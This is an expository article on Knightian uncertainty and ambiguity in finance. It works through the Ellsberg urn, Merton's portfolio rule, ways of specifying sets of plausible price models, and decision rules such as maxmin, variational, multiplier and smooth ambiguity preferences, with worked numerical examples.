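# Knightian uncertainty: choosing when the price model is unknown, and inferring preferences and beliefs from choices

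## What it means to be uncertain about the model

Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, is uncertainty that a person cannot express as a probability. Someone who bets on a fair coin faces risk, because she knows the odds but not the outcome. Someone who buys shares faces Knightian uncertainty, because nobody knows the odds on next year's prices. Many probability models of how prices move fit the past about equally well, and an investor may have no good basis for weighting one against another. The theory covers what such an investor should do, and how much an observer can infer from her choices about her tastes and beliefs, including her doubts about the model.

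### Knight's distinction

Knightian uncertainty is named after the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that someone can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can. The difference depends on whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn down, but from its records on thousands of houses it knows how losses spread across the group, so it can treat them as a regular cost. A manufacturer with a new product is in a situation close to unique, so it has no such group to consult and has to rely on judgement.

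Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in order to explain profit. Under perfect competition, prices settle at the level of costs and leave no profit. Measurable risk does not change this, since firms can plan for it, so Knight attributed the profits and losses of actual businesses to unmeasurable uncertainty. But he did not think the distinction affected how a person acts in a single case. He wrote that a person facing one decision turns an opinion into a fraction of successes over trials, and feels about it as about any other odds. If he was right, an investor choosing a portfolio can ignore Knightian uncertainty. Largely for this reason, Kenneth Arrow doubted in a 1951 review of theories of choice that the distinction was very useful.

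### An urn that no single probability fits

To test Knight's remark, an observer needs some way to read probabilities off behaviour, and the usual way is through bets. A person who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine thinks rain more likely. In 1954 the statistician L. J. Savage, developing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, set out axioms for choices of this sort. If a person's choices satisfy them, there is one set of probabilities p, and one utility function u attaching a number to each outcome x, such that the person always takes the action with the highest expected utility:

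E[u] = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Savage offered the axioms as rules that a reasonable person would want to obey. Anyone who obeys them treats all uncertainty as risk, whatever its source.

The best-known counterexample is in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Ellsberg asked readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The reader chooses first between the top two bets below, then between the bottom two.

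| Bet on | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A very common answer is to take red over black, and then black or yellow over red or yellow. Set the utility of $100 at 1 and that of $0 at 0, so that the expected utility of each bet is just the probability of winning it. Then:

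- red over black requires p(red) > p(black);
- black or yellow over red or yellow requires p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and hence p(black) > p(red).

No probabilities satisfy both lines. A different attitude to money doesn't help, because any utility function that ranks $100 above $0 can be rescaled to assign them the same two values.

These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires a choice between two actions not to depend on any event in which both pay the same. Yellow is such an event in each pair, since it pays nothing on both of the first two bets and $100 on both of the last two. Yet it changes the choice, because adding yellow to black produces a bet on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, while adding yellow to red turns a bet with known odds into one with unknown odds.

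Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", largely from other theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Savage was among those who saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms and stood by the choices. These answers don't measure how common the pattern is in the population, but they show that careful people can hold such preferences after thinking about them, which is the evidence needed to argue against the axioms as rules of rational choice.

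Knight imagined two men betting on an urn of red and black balls, one who knows the proportions and one who does not, and supposed that in a single decision the second would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's evidence counts against this. He put nearly the same case to people, with one urn of 50 red and 50 black balls and another of 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from the known urn whichever colour they were betting on. Letting them first see a small sample from the unknown urn, say one red ball and one black, reduced this preference only a little.

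A person with no reason to favour black over yellow can give them equal weight, assign a probability of one third to each colour, and be indifferent within each pair of bets. Some of Ellsberg's respondents reasoned this way. Ellsberg answered that a person can do this and still ask how much the resulting estimate is worth. That judgement depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. It cannot be included in the probabilities, because they already reflect all the evidence that bears on them. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for the quality of the information that a person judges in this way.

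The bettor at the urn has partial information. Red has probability 1/3, black has some probability λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. This leaves a set of possible probability laws, called priors, of the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), one for each λ. A decision rule for this situation has to work with the whole set. *Market Making with Model Uncertainty* (Roh and Ye, 2015) restates one such rule, maxmin, which chooses the action whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

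### An investor with a doubtful estimate

For an investor the place of the urn is taken by a price model, meaning a full probability law for how asset prices move. Take an investor who can keep money in a bank account at an interest rate r of 2% a year or buy a stock. Her best estimate is that the stock returns 8% a year on average, with a volatility σ of 20%, which is roughly the standard deviation of a year's return. The simplest model with these ingredients holds all of them constant. In the notation of the mathematicians Cox, Hobson and Obłój (2012), in *Utility theory front to back*, the price P changes over a short time dt according to

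dP/P = r dt + σ(θ dt + dB)

Here B is a Brownian motion, a random path whose change over any period is normally distributed with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the period. The constant θ is the Sharpe ratio, which is the stock's expected return minus the interest rate, divided by its volatility. For this investor θ = (0.08 − 0.02)/0.20 = 0.3. The drift, r + σθ, is the steady part of the stock's return, and here it equals 8%.

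Her tastes need a utility function too. Power utility is the standard choice:

u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ = 1

The number γ is relative risk aversion, defined as −w·u″(w)/u′(w), and with power utility it is the same at every level of wealth w. Our investor has γ = 3, so she would give up about 1.5% of her wealth to avoid a gamble with even chances of gaining or losing 10% of it.

Suppose first that she trusts the model completely and wants the highest expected utility of her wealth at some future date T. If she keeps a constant share φ of her wealth in the stock, rebalancing as prices move, her wealth at that date is

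W(T) = W(0) · exp[(r + φσθ − ½φ²σ²)T + φσB(T)]

Because B(T) is normally distributed, the expected utility has a closed form. It equals the utility of a sure investment that grows at the yearly rate

r + φσθ − ½γφ²σ²

The middle term is the extra return from holding stock, which rises in proportion to the share. The last term is the cost of the risk, and it rises with the square of the share, so at some point more stock stops being worth it. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives that point:

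φ = θ/(γσ)

This is Merton's rule, after the economist Robert Merton, who also showed that varying the share with wealth or time does no better. With these numbers φ = 0.3/(3 × 0.2) = 0.5, so she puts half her money in the stock. That portfolio is worth as much to her as a sure 3.5% a year. Putting everything in the stock would be worth exactly 2%, the same as the bank. The same share is best if she also spends a fixed fraction of her wealth as she goes along, a case Cox and colleagues work through.

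θ is hard to estimate. Prices recorded at short intervals give a good estimate of volatility, but only a longer period of data improves the estimate of the average return. After 25 years of data at 20% volatility, the standard error of the average is 20%/√25, or four percentage points. Her 8% is therefore compatible with a true figure of 4%, for which Merton's share is one sixth, or of 12%, for which it is five sixths. If the true figure is 4% and she holds half her wealth in the stock, the portfolio is worth the same to her as a certain 1.5% a year, which is less than the bank pays. She could assign probabilities to the possible drifts and maximise expected utility, as Savage would have advised. An investor under Knightian uncertainty cannot settle on those probabilities, just as Ellsberg's bettor cannot settle on probabilities for the number of black balls.

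### From preferences to actions, and back

So far we have considered the forward problem, in which we start with an investor's utility function and her beliefs about prices and work out her best action. In the inverse problem, we start with her actions and look for the preferences and beliefs that make them best. Cox and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring the inverse problem, since an observer can measure what people hold and spend but cannot see their utility functions, and attempts to elicit these functions by direct questions run into paradoxes and inconsistencies.

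How much an observer can infer about an investor's preferences and beliefs depends on what the observer sees. Suppose the observer sees only that the investor holds half their money in stock, knows the interest rate and the volatility, and assumes that the investor has power utility and trusts one model. Merton's rule then gives only one equation, θ/γ = φσ = 0.1. An investor with γ = 3 who expects 8% from the stock satisfies it, as does one with γ = 2 who expects 6% and one with γ = 1 who expects 4%. These investors are observationally equivalent on this evidence because their different preferences and beliefs lead to the same holding.

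An investor's whole plan, which specifies how much she would hold and spend at every level of wealth and every date, gives more information about the shape of her utility function than a single holding does. If the share in stock is one half at every level of wealth, her relative risk aversion is constant, whereas a share that rose with wealth would suggest that her relative risk aversion falls as she gets richer. Fischer Black started from the whole plan in 1968, and the question of what it implies about preferences is now called the inverse Merton problem. But a full plan is hard to observe, because a person has only one level of wealth on any given day, and there is no record of what she would have done with twice as much. A fund that trades by written rules might disclose its full plan, but a private investor's choices show only a single path. When Philip Dybvig and Chris Rogers tried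 in 1997 to recover a utility function from one path of consumption, they had to make the strong assumption that the function does not change over time.

Observers may also see demand at many prices, which Andreu Mas-Colell used in 1977 to recover consumers' preferences. For the investor, the interest rate can serve as the price that changes. If it rises from 2% to 5% while beliefs about the stock stay the same, the investor with γ = 3 who expects 8% cuts her share from a half to a quarter. The one with γ = 2 who expects 6% cuts hers to an eighth, and the one with γ = 1 who expects 4% sells the stock short. The second observation distinguishes investors who all held one half at the first. This inference depends entirely on the assumption that beliefs about the stock did not change with the interest rate. If each investor had raised her expected return by the same three points, all of them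 would still hold one half.

In each of these cases the investor has a single price model in mind, even if the observer does not know which. Under Knightian uncertainty, the observer also has to infer the investor's set of priors and the rule she uses to act on it. Cox and colleagues proved their theorem for investors who maximise expected utility under one price model, but at the end of their paper they raised the problem of recovering both preferences and beliefs about model uncertainty from agents' actions. Researchers had already studied the forward problem of how to choose under such uncertainty. Cox and colleagues called the inverse problem "an even more ambitious task" than the other extensions they listed, and left it open. They suspected that partial answers might still be possible in settings too complex for the full utility function to be identified, that is, fixed uniquely by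 the observations up to changes that never affect choice. For instance, an observer might still be able to tell whether an investor's risk aversion falls as her wealth rises.

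## Writing down the price models that might be true

An investor has to decide for herself which price models are possible, whereas Ellsberg's bettor can work out the possible probabilities from the number of red balls she is told. A common way is to start from a reference model, the single price model she thinks best, and then decide how far from it the truth might lie and in which directions. In our example, the reference model is the one the investor has used so far, with a Sharpe ratio θ of 0.3.

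### Why the drift is harder to estimate than the volatility

Suppose the investor knows the interest rate and the volatility, and wants to estimate a constant θ from N years of prices. In the reference model the log return over the whole period is (r + σθ − ½σ²)N + σB(N). If she subtracts the known terms and divides by σN, she gets

estimate of θ = θ + B(N)/N

Because B(N) has variance N, the standard error of this estimate is 1/√N. The estimate uses only the first and last prices, so recording prices every minute would not help. After 25 years the standard error is 0.2, which is large next to an estimate of 0.3. The standard error falls to 0.1 after 100 years and 0.05 after 400.

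Volatility, unlike the average return, can be estimated more precisely by recording the price more often. One can estimate the variance σ² by dividing a period of h years into n equal intervals, adding up the squared returns, and dividing the sum by h. Merton (1980) showed in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* that the variance of this estimate is about 2σ⁴/n, which shrinks as n grows, while the variance of the estimated average return is σ²/h for any n. If volatility is 20%, one year of 252 daily returns gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points for the volatility and 20 points for the average return.

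Merton also fitted three models to American share returns from 1926 to 1978. In the first, the expected return above the interest rate was proportional to the market's variance; in the second, it was proportional to the market's volatility; and in the third, it was constant. The estimates of this excess return averaged 8.3%, 12.0% and 10.4% a year respectively over the 52 years, and Merton thought the realised returns were unlikely to be enough to reject any of the models.

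### An interval for the Sharpe ratio

If most of the doubt concerns the drift, the simplest set of priors puts bounds on it and leaves the volatility alone. Chen and Epstein (2002), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, called one such set κ-ignorance. For a single stock it contains every price model of the form

dP/P = r dt + σ((θ + g) dt + dB), with −κ ≤ g ≤ κ

The distortion g can change over time and depend on past prices, as long as it stays within the bounds. The ambiguity width κ is half the width of the interval of Sharpe ratios the investor thinks possible. With κ = 0.1, our investor thinks the Sharpe ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, so the expected return could be anywhere from 6% to 10% a year.

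Epstein and Ji (2013), in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, explain this set with a sequence of urns. In each period of length h, someone draws a ball from a new urn, and the random part of the price, B, goes up by √h if the ball is red and down by √h if it is green. The investor knows only that the share of red balls is within ½κ√h of one half. With κ = 0.1 and one urn per trading day, the share lies between 49.7% and 50.3%. These two extremes are very hard to tell apart, but their expected annual returns differ by four percentage points.

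Each urn can have a different mix, so the investor can't learn about the next draw from past ones, and the interval never narrows. Chen and Epstein regard κ-ignorance as describing someone who has already learned all she can. It suits an investor who has no view on how her errors change over time. With several sources of randomness, each can have its own κ, which is useful if she trusts her model more for some assets than for others. Chen and Epstein suggest that this may help explain why investors in many countries hold so few foreign shares, if those shares seem more ambiguous to them than domestic ones. The set is also rectangular, a property that keeps maxmin choices consistent over time.

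### Distances from a reference model

An alternative to bounding each distortion is to choose a measure of distance between probability laws and include every law within some radius of the reference model. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought this approach into economics from engineering, use relative entropy. For a reference model P and an alternative Q it is

R(Q, P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)]

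which is the expected log-likelihood ratio of the two models when Q is true. It is zero if the models coincide and positive otherwise. When they differ only by a distortion g of the Sharpe ratio over N years, it equals half the expected sum of g² over time:

R(Q, P) = ½ E_Q[∫₀ᴺ g² dt]

A constant distortion of 0.1 for 25 years has a relative entropy of ½ × 0.01 × 25 = 0.125. So does a distortion of 0.5 that lasts only one year. An entropy ball with this radius therefore contains a model in which our investor's Sharpe ratio drops from 0.3 to −0.2 for a year. κ-ignorance with κ = 0.1 excludes that model. The entropy ball suits an investor who trusts her reference model on average over a long period but thinks it could be badly wrong for a while.

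Many applications replace the radius with a penalty. The investor values an action at the lowest value of E_Q[u] + c·R(Q, P) over all models Q, and a larger c keeps the worst model closer to the reference model. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006) showed how these formulations relate to each other and to the maxmin rule in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*.

Relative entropy belongs to a wider family of divergences, which Guan, Liang and Ma (2025), in *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity*, define by averaging a convex function f of the likelihood ratio under the reference model. Choosing f(s) = s log s gives relative entropy. Their definition adds a penalty for any probability that the alternative puts on outcomes the reference model rules out, and for relative entropy this penalty is infinite. Suppose the investor builds her reference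 model from past data, giving each of her 25 yearly returns a probability of 1/25. Every model in an entropy ball around it puts all its probability on those 25 returns, so none allows a crash worse than the worst year on record.

The Wasserstein distance does not have this limitation. It measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E|X − Y|

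where the minimum is over all joint distributions in which X has law P and Y has law Q. This distance is in the same units as the returns. A ball with a radius of one percentage point around the investor's list contains the model in which every yearly return is one point lower. It also contains the model in which the worst return is 25 points lower and the others are unchanged.

Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections*, put a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the drift, which they estimate from past data. The drift is drawn once, at the start, and the investor learns about it as she watches prices. She is unsure only about the distribution it was drawn from. They object to sets that allow a new distortion at every instant, as κ-ignorance does, because guarding against the lowest drift at each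 moment makes an investor too pessimistic over horizons of days or weeks. In their simulations and on real data, their approach was less pessimistic than one that renews the distortions, with the radii matched. However, their set is not rectangular, so the investor has to commit to her plan at the outset.

### Choosing the size by detection error

The modeller must choose how large to make each of these sets. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, proposed including models that would be hard to tell from the reference model with the data available. They imagine a statistician who has N years of prices and two candidate models that he considers equally likely beforehand. He picks the model that gives the data the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability is the chance that he picks the wrong model.

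For our investor, let the alternative be a model whose Sharpe ratio is lower than the reference model's by a constant κ. The log-likelihood ratio of the alternative to the reference model is

ℓ = −κB(N) − ½κ²N

If the reference model is true, B(N) is normal with mean zero and variance N, so ℓ is normal with mean −½κ²N and standard deviation κ√N. The statistician makes an error when ℓ is positive, which means it has to exceed its mean by κ√N/2 standard deviations. If the alternative is true, B(N) has mean −κN instead, the mean of ℓ becomes +½κ²N, and the chance that ℓ is negative is the same as before. The two kinds of error are therefore equally likely, and

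detection-error probability = Φ(−κ√N/2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability is 50% when κ = 0, since the statistician might as well toss a coin, and falls towards zero as κ or N grows. For κ = 0.1 and 25 years of data it is Φ(−0.25), or about 40%. With 100 years it is Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

| Ambiguity width κ | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 36% | 31% |
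| 0.2 | 31% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 4% | 0.6% |

Anderson and colleagues did this calculation for 200 quarters (50 years). The error probability is 8% for a distortion of 0.2 in the quarterly Sharpe ratio and under 1% for a distortion of 0.4. They considered distortions hard to detect up to somewhat less than 0.2 and easy to detect at 0.4. Sharpe ratios grow with the square root of the time unit, so 0.2 per quarter is 0.4 per year. The best trade-off between return and risk in their data was a Sharpe ratio of about 0.25 per quarter. They concluded that doubts about models this hard to detect could explain much of the reward for holding shares, though not all of it.

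More complicated models may have no formula for the error probability, but an economist can estimate it by simulating data from each model and counting how often the test picks the wrong one. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) does this with samples of 74 observations to measure how much model uncertainty a given penalty c implies in a model of government debt. The calibration also has to be redone for each setting. Anderson and colleagues found that for a given c, the worst-case model is easier to detect in an economy where changes in growth persist than in one where they do not, so they recommend keeping the error probability fixed across settings and letting c vary.

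### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A high detection error is a reason to include a model, but it does not justify leaving out models further from the reference model. With 25 years of data, κ = 0.1 is only half a standard error of the estimated Sharpe ratio. If the reference model comes from such a sample, the true expected return will be outside the investor's range of plus or minus two percentage points about 62% of the time. For the range to contain the true value in 95% of samples, κ would have to be 1.96/√N, or 0.39 here, and the detection error would then be 16% for any N.

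At κ = 0.39 she has the opposite problem. Her Sharpe ratios run from −0.09 to 0.69, so the stock's expected return might be lower than the bank's. In *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, Lin and Riedel (2014) showed that a maxmin investor holds none of the stock if the interest rate lies within her interval of drifts. Our investor would therefore keep all her money in the bank, even though her best estimate is that the stock will return 8% and the bank 2%. A set is probably too wide if it contains models the data could easily reject, or if the investor's choice stays the same over a wide range of estimates. Making a set rectangular can also widen it too much. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) warn that this can make the decision problem degenerate if the set already allows for misspecified models.

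If the set of models is too narrow, the investor behaves almost as if her estimate were exact. Under Merton's rule, revising the expected return by one percentage point changes her share in the stock by more than eight points, so her portfolio follows the errors in her estimates and its results vary a lot between samples. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, therefore propose choosing the size of the set by how the portfolio performs on new data. They show that a small amount of robustness greatly reduces the variance of the results, while its effect on their mean is almost ten times smaller. An investor can estimate this trade-off for each size by repeatedly resampling the data, then choose the size she prefers. She must be able to measure performance to use this method, and it can lead to a different size from the detection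 error criterion, which depends only on whether the models are plausible.

### Uncertain volatility and impossible events

Epstein and Ji include volatility in the ambiguity, although it is easy to measure, because a good measurement of past volatility need not be a good guide to the future. Merton's figures, for example, imply an annual volatility of about 46% for American shares in 1930–34 and 11% in 1962–66. Economists have models of how volatility changes, but two models can fit the past about equally well and imply quite different decisions. Epstein and Ji suggest that an investor in this position should consider every volatility path that lies between the two models' values at each moment. More generally, she can specify an interval, say from 15% to 25%, and allow any path within it. This suits someone who holds options, or who thinks that markets could change in ways that her data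 do not cover.

Such an interval creates a problem that ambiguity about drift does not. Suppose two price models have constant volatilities of 15% and 25%. The sum of squared changes in the log price over one year, measured at finer and finer intervals, converges with probability one to 0.15² = 0.0225 under the first model and 0.25² = 0.0625 under the second. The models are therefore mutually singular, meaning that an event that is certain under one is impossible under the other. Two models that differ only in drift, within the bounds of κ-ignorance, have the same impossible events over any finite period, because the likelihood ratio between them is always positive and finite.

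This rules out some of the tools described above. The relative entropy between the two volatility models is infinite, so no entropy ball around one of them contains the other. Their detection-error probability is zero if the statistician sees the whole price path, so it cannot help in choosing the width of the interval. Real prices are observed only at separate times, which makes the models harder to tell apart, but a year of daily data would still be enough to distinguish a constant volatility of 15% from a constant 25%. Epstein and Ji point out that the ambiguity remains even then, because the investor is unsure about next year's volatility, which under her set of models can differ from last year's.

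When no single model determines which events are impossible, the investor can ignore only those with probability zero under every model in the set. Lin and Riedel build their portfolio theory on this convention. Some basic results in probability that hold for a single probability law can fail for such a family of models. Klein and Köstenberger (2026), in *Can the L^1-L^∞ Duality Be Restored for Non-Dominated Families of Probability Measures?*, recover one of these results, a duality between spaces of measures and of bounded random variables, by enlarging the collection of events that have probabilities. Their method covers the standard price model with unknown constant volatility and drift.

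An option seller who knows the stock's volatility can in theory reproduce the option's payoff exactly by trading the stock, and the cost of doing so fixes the option's price. Epstein and Ji show that when she knows only an interval for the volatility, she cannot in general hedge perfectly, and hedging arguments determine only a range of prices.

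## Choosing a rule for deciding under many possible models

An investor with a set of possible price models also needs a rule for using them to rank her actions. Economists have proposed several such rules, each of which keeps most of the axioms of expected utility and weakens one or two.

One bet is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a broker offers our investor a bet on a newly listed company. She wins 100 if its shares are higher in a year's time and loses 60 otherwise. The company has no price history, so all she can say about the chance p of a rise is that it lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The sums are tiny next to her wealth, so her utility over them is close to linear and we can set u(x) = x. The expected utility of the bet is then

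100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

which runs from −12 at p = 0.3 to 36 at p = 0.6 and crosses zero at p = 0.375. Refusing the bet is worth 0. An investor who maximises expected utility has to settle on one chance. If she settles on the midpoint, 0.45, the bet is worth 12 and she takes it.

### Maxmin and the value of a hedge

Most of the rules weaken an axiom called independence, which is easiest to state in a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. Nobody knows the odds of the states of the world, but the prize in each state can be a lottery with known odds. A person can therefore mix actions f and h with weight t, which gives her, in every state, the outcome of f with probability t and the outcome of h with probability 1 − t. Independence requires that if she prefers f to g, she also prefers the mixture of f and h to the mixture of g and h, whatever h is. Expected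 utility follows from this axiom together with a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and monotonicity, which means that an action with a better outcome in every state is a better action.

Independence rules out a preference for hedging. Suppose the broker also offers the reverse bet, which wins 100 if the shares do not rise and loses 60 if they do. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets has an expected value of 20 whether or not the shares rise, so its expected value does not depend on the unknown chance of a rise. Someone who dislikes ambiguity therefore has a reason to value the mixture more than either bet.

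Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, made two changes to allow for this. They required independence only when h is a sure outcome, a condition they called certainty independence, since a sure outcome cannot hedge anything. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between f and g, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as f. They proved that a person satisfies these axioms and the remaining ones exactly when she ranks actions by

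V(f) = min over p in M of E_p[u(f)]

for some utility function u and some closed, convex set of priors M. If she is not indifferent between everything, her preferences determine M uniquely.

With M running from 0.3 to 0.6, the bet is worth −12 and the investor refuses it. The reverse bet is worth 4, its expected utility at p = 0.6. She is indifferent between the original bet and a sure loss of 12. Independence requires her to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with the reverse bet, but the mixture with the original bet is worth 20 and the mixture with the sure loss is worth −4. If she mixes each with a sure gain of 50 instead, both mixtures are worth 19, as certainty independence requires.

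Maxmin is often criticized as too pessimistic. Our investor refuses the bet even though its expected value is positive for three quarters of the interval, and she would value it no more highly if she learned that the chance could be as high as 0.9 rather than 0.6. The strength of this criticism depends on where the set M comes from. In the theorem, M is whatever set fits the person's choices, and it can be smaller than the set of all models she cannot rule out. If she acts as though the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.5, her worst case is +4 and she takes the bet. But Gilboa and Schmeidler also offered their result as support for the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended the minimax rule for experimenters with no prior distribution. The criticism is stronger in Wald's setting, because the statistical problem fixes the set and the experimenter cannot shrink it to suit her temperament.

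### Giving some weight to the best case

One remedy is to take the best case into account as well. The α-maxmin rule, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, values an action at

V(f) = α · (lowest expected utility over M) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility over M)

Our investor's bet is worth 36 − 48α. At α = 0.5 it is worth 12, the same as expected utility at the midpoint. She takes the bet as long as α is below 0.75. Chen and Xu (2026), in *α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims*, use the rule for an investor who will also receive a payment with an unknown relationship to market returns. They put α on the best case instead of the worst, so readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one uses.

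The α-maxmin rule keeps certainty independence but drops uncertainty aversion, so a person can like ambiguity in some choices and dislike it in others. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed axioms in 2004 meant to describe α-maxmin and nothing else, but *The α-MEU model* (Eichberger, Grant and colleagues, 2011) showed that with finitely many states only α = 0 and α = 1 satisfy them. *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Hartmann, 2021) gave axioms that work for every α except one half. These axioms compare actions with their mirror images, as our investor's bet mirrors the reverse bet. Roughly, a person may dislike mixing two actions as long as she likes mixing their mirror images enough to make up for it, and how much is enough depends on α.

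Raising α can also have the same effect on choices as widening the set. If α is 0.75 and the chance runs from 0.3 to 0.6, every bet on these shares has the same value as under pure maxmin with a chance between 0.375 and 0.525. So someone who takes the best case into account may choose exactly like a maxmin agent with a smaller set, and an observer could not tell from her choices between actions which she is. This weakens α-maxmin as an answer to the charge of pessimism, at least for α above one half, because pure maxmin with a less extreme set would lead to the same choices.

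### Putting a price on distant models

Under maxmin a chance of 0.30 counts in full and a chance of 0.29 does not count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced this sharp edge with a cost k(p) for each prior:

V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + k(p) }

The cost is never negative and is zero for at least one prior. People often picture an opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt the decision maker but faces a higher cost for less plausible ones. Maxmin is the case in which the cost is zero inside M and infinite outside it. Expected utility is the case in which one prior has zero cost and all others have infinite cost.

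The multiplier rule of Hansen and Sargent, which appeared earlier as a penalty on relative entropy, is the variational rule with k(p) = c·R(p, q), where q is the reference model. The minimisation has a closed form, which Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, makes the centre of his analysis:

V(f) = −c · log E_q[exp(−u(f)/c)]

The worst-case prior multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by exp(−u/c) and rescales, so it moves probability towards bad outcomes. With a reference chance of winning of 0.45 and c = 100, the weights are 0.45e^(−1) = 0.166 for winning and 0.55e^(0.6) = 1.002 for losing, so the worst-case chance of winning is 0.14. The expected utility at that chance is −37.3 and the penalty adds 21.8, so the value is −15.5 and the investor refuses the bet. With c = 1,000, the worst-case chance is 0.41, the expected utility is 5.73 and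 the penalty adds 3.12, so she takes the bet at a value of about 8.9. She is indifferent when c is about 255. These figures don't use her interval from 0.3 to 0.6, and at c = 100 the worst-case chance is far below it.

If the cost instead grows with the square of the distance from the reference chance q, k(p) = c(p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), the value is the mean minus 1/(2c) times the variance, as long as the worst-case chance stays above zero. This is the mean-variance criterion that Harry Markowitz brought to portfolio choice. At a reference chance of 0.45, our bet has a variance of 6,336, so its value is 8.8 with c = 1,000 and −19.7 with c = 100.

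The axiom behind all the variational rules is even weaker than certainty independence. If a person mixes f and g with a sure outcome at a fixed weight, replacing that outcome with another sure one must not reverse her preference between the mixtures, but changing the weight may. So the size of a bet can matter. With c = 100, our investor refuses a bet that wins 100 or loses 60, but at a tenth of the stakes the bet is worth +0.9 to her and she takes it. A maxmin investor with the same linear utility refuses the bet at every size. Variational preferences therefore better suit someone who finds a doubtful model good enough for small decisions but not for large ones.

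Strzalecki showed that adding Savage's sure-thing principle, applied to actions whose prizes can be lotteries, singles out the multiplier rule from the variational family, provided at least three separate events matter to the person. The result is surprising because Ellsberg's three-colour urn is the standard counterexample to that principle. If a modeller treats each colour as a state, the closed form above is expected utility with a more concave utility function, so it cannot reproduce the three-colour choices. The multiplier rule does reproduce the choices between two urns, because it treats known odds differently from unknown ones. With c = 100, our investor would value a lottery with a known 45% chance of winning 100 and a 55% chance of losing 60 at +12. She values the bet on the shares at −15.5, although her best estimate of the chance of winning it is also 45%.

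### Averaging over models

A person who is willing to judge how likely each model in the set is can put a prior μ over the models and work out the expected utility of an action under each one. *Classical Subjective Expected Utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) shows that averaging these values using μ gives the expected utility under a single law, the average of the models. With half the weight on a chance of 0.3 and half on 0.6, the average chance is 0.45 and the bet is worth 12 again.

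The smooth ambiguity rule, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, bends the expected utilities before averaging them:

V(f) = E_μ[ v(E_p[u(f)]) ]

Here v is an increasing function. If it is a straight line, the person is neutral towards ambiguity. If it is concave, a bad model lowers her valuation of an option more than an equally good one raises it. Klibanoff and colleagues take μ and its models to describe her information, and v to describe her taste for ambiguity. Maxmin separates the two less cleanly, because a large set M can reflect either poor information or a cautious temperament.

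For v we can use the exponential −exp(−ax), which Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, also use (up to rescaling) in their example of a trader. The expected utility of the bet is −12 under one model and 36 under the other, so the sure sum that is just as good is

−(1/a) · log(½e^(12a) + ½e^(−36a))

This value is 9.1 for a = 0.01, close to zero for a = 0.05, −5.2 for a = 0.1 and −11.3 for a = 1. It approaches the maxmin value of −12 as a grows, and 12 as a shrinks. At a = 0.01 the function v has the same shape as the exponential in the multiplier rule with c = 100, but the smooth rule gives 9.1 and the multiplier rule gives −15.5. The results differ because the smooth rule applies this curvature only to the differences between models, while the multiplier rule applies it to the difference between winning and losing, most of which would remain even if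 the investor knew the chance exactly.

Greinecker and Kuzmics also point out that their maxmin trader stays out of the market for a range of prices, while their smooth trader almost always buys or sells at least a little. Likewise, a smooth investor takes some small fraction of our bet however large a is, because the bet's average value is positive.

Klibanoff and colleagues derived their rule from two sets of preferences, one over ordinary actions and one over bets on which model is true. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, needed only preferences over ordinary actions. Their main axiom weakens both Savage's sure-thing principle and the independence axiom. They give special attention to the case where the person believes that enough data would reveal the true model.

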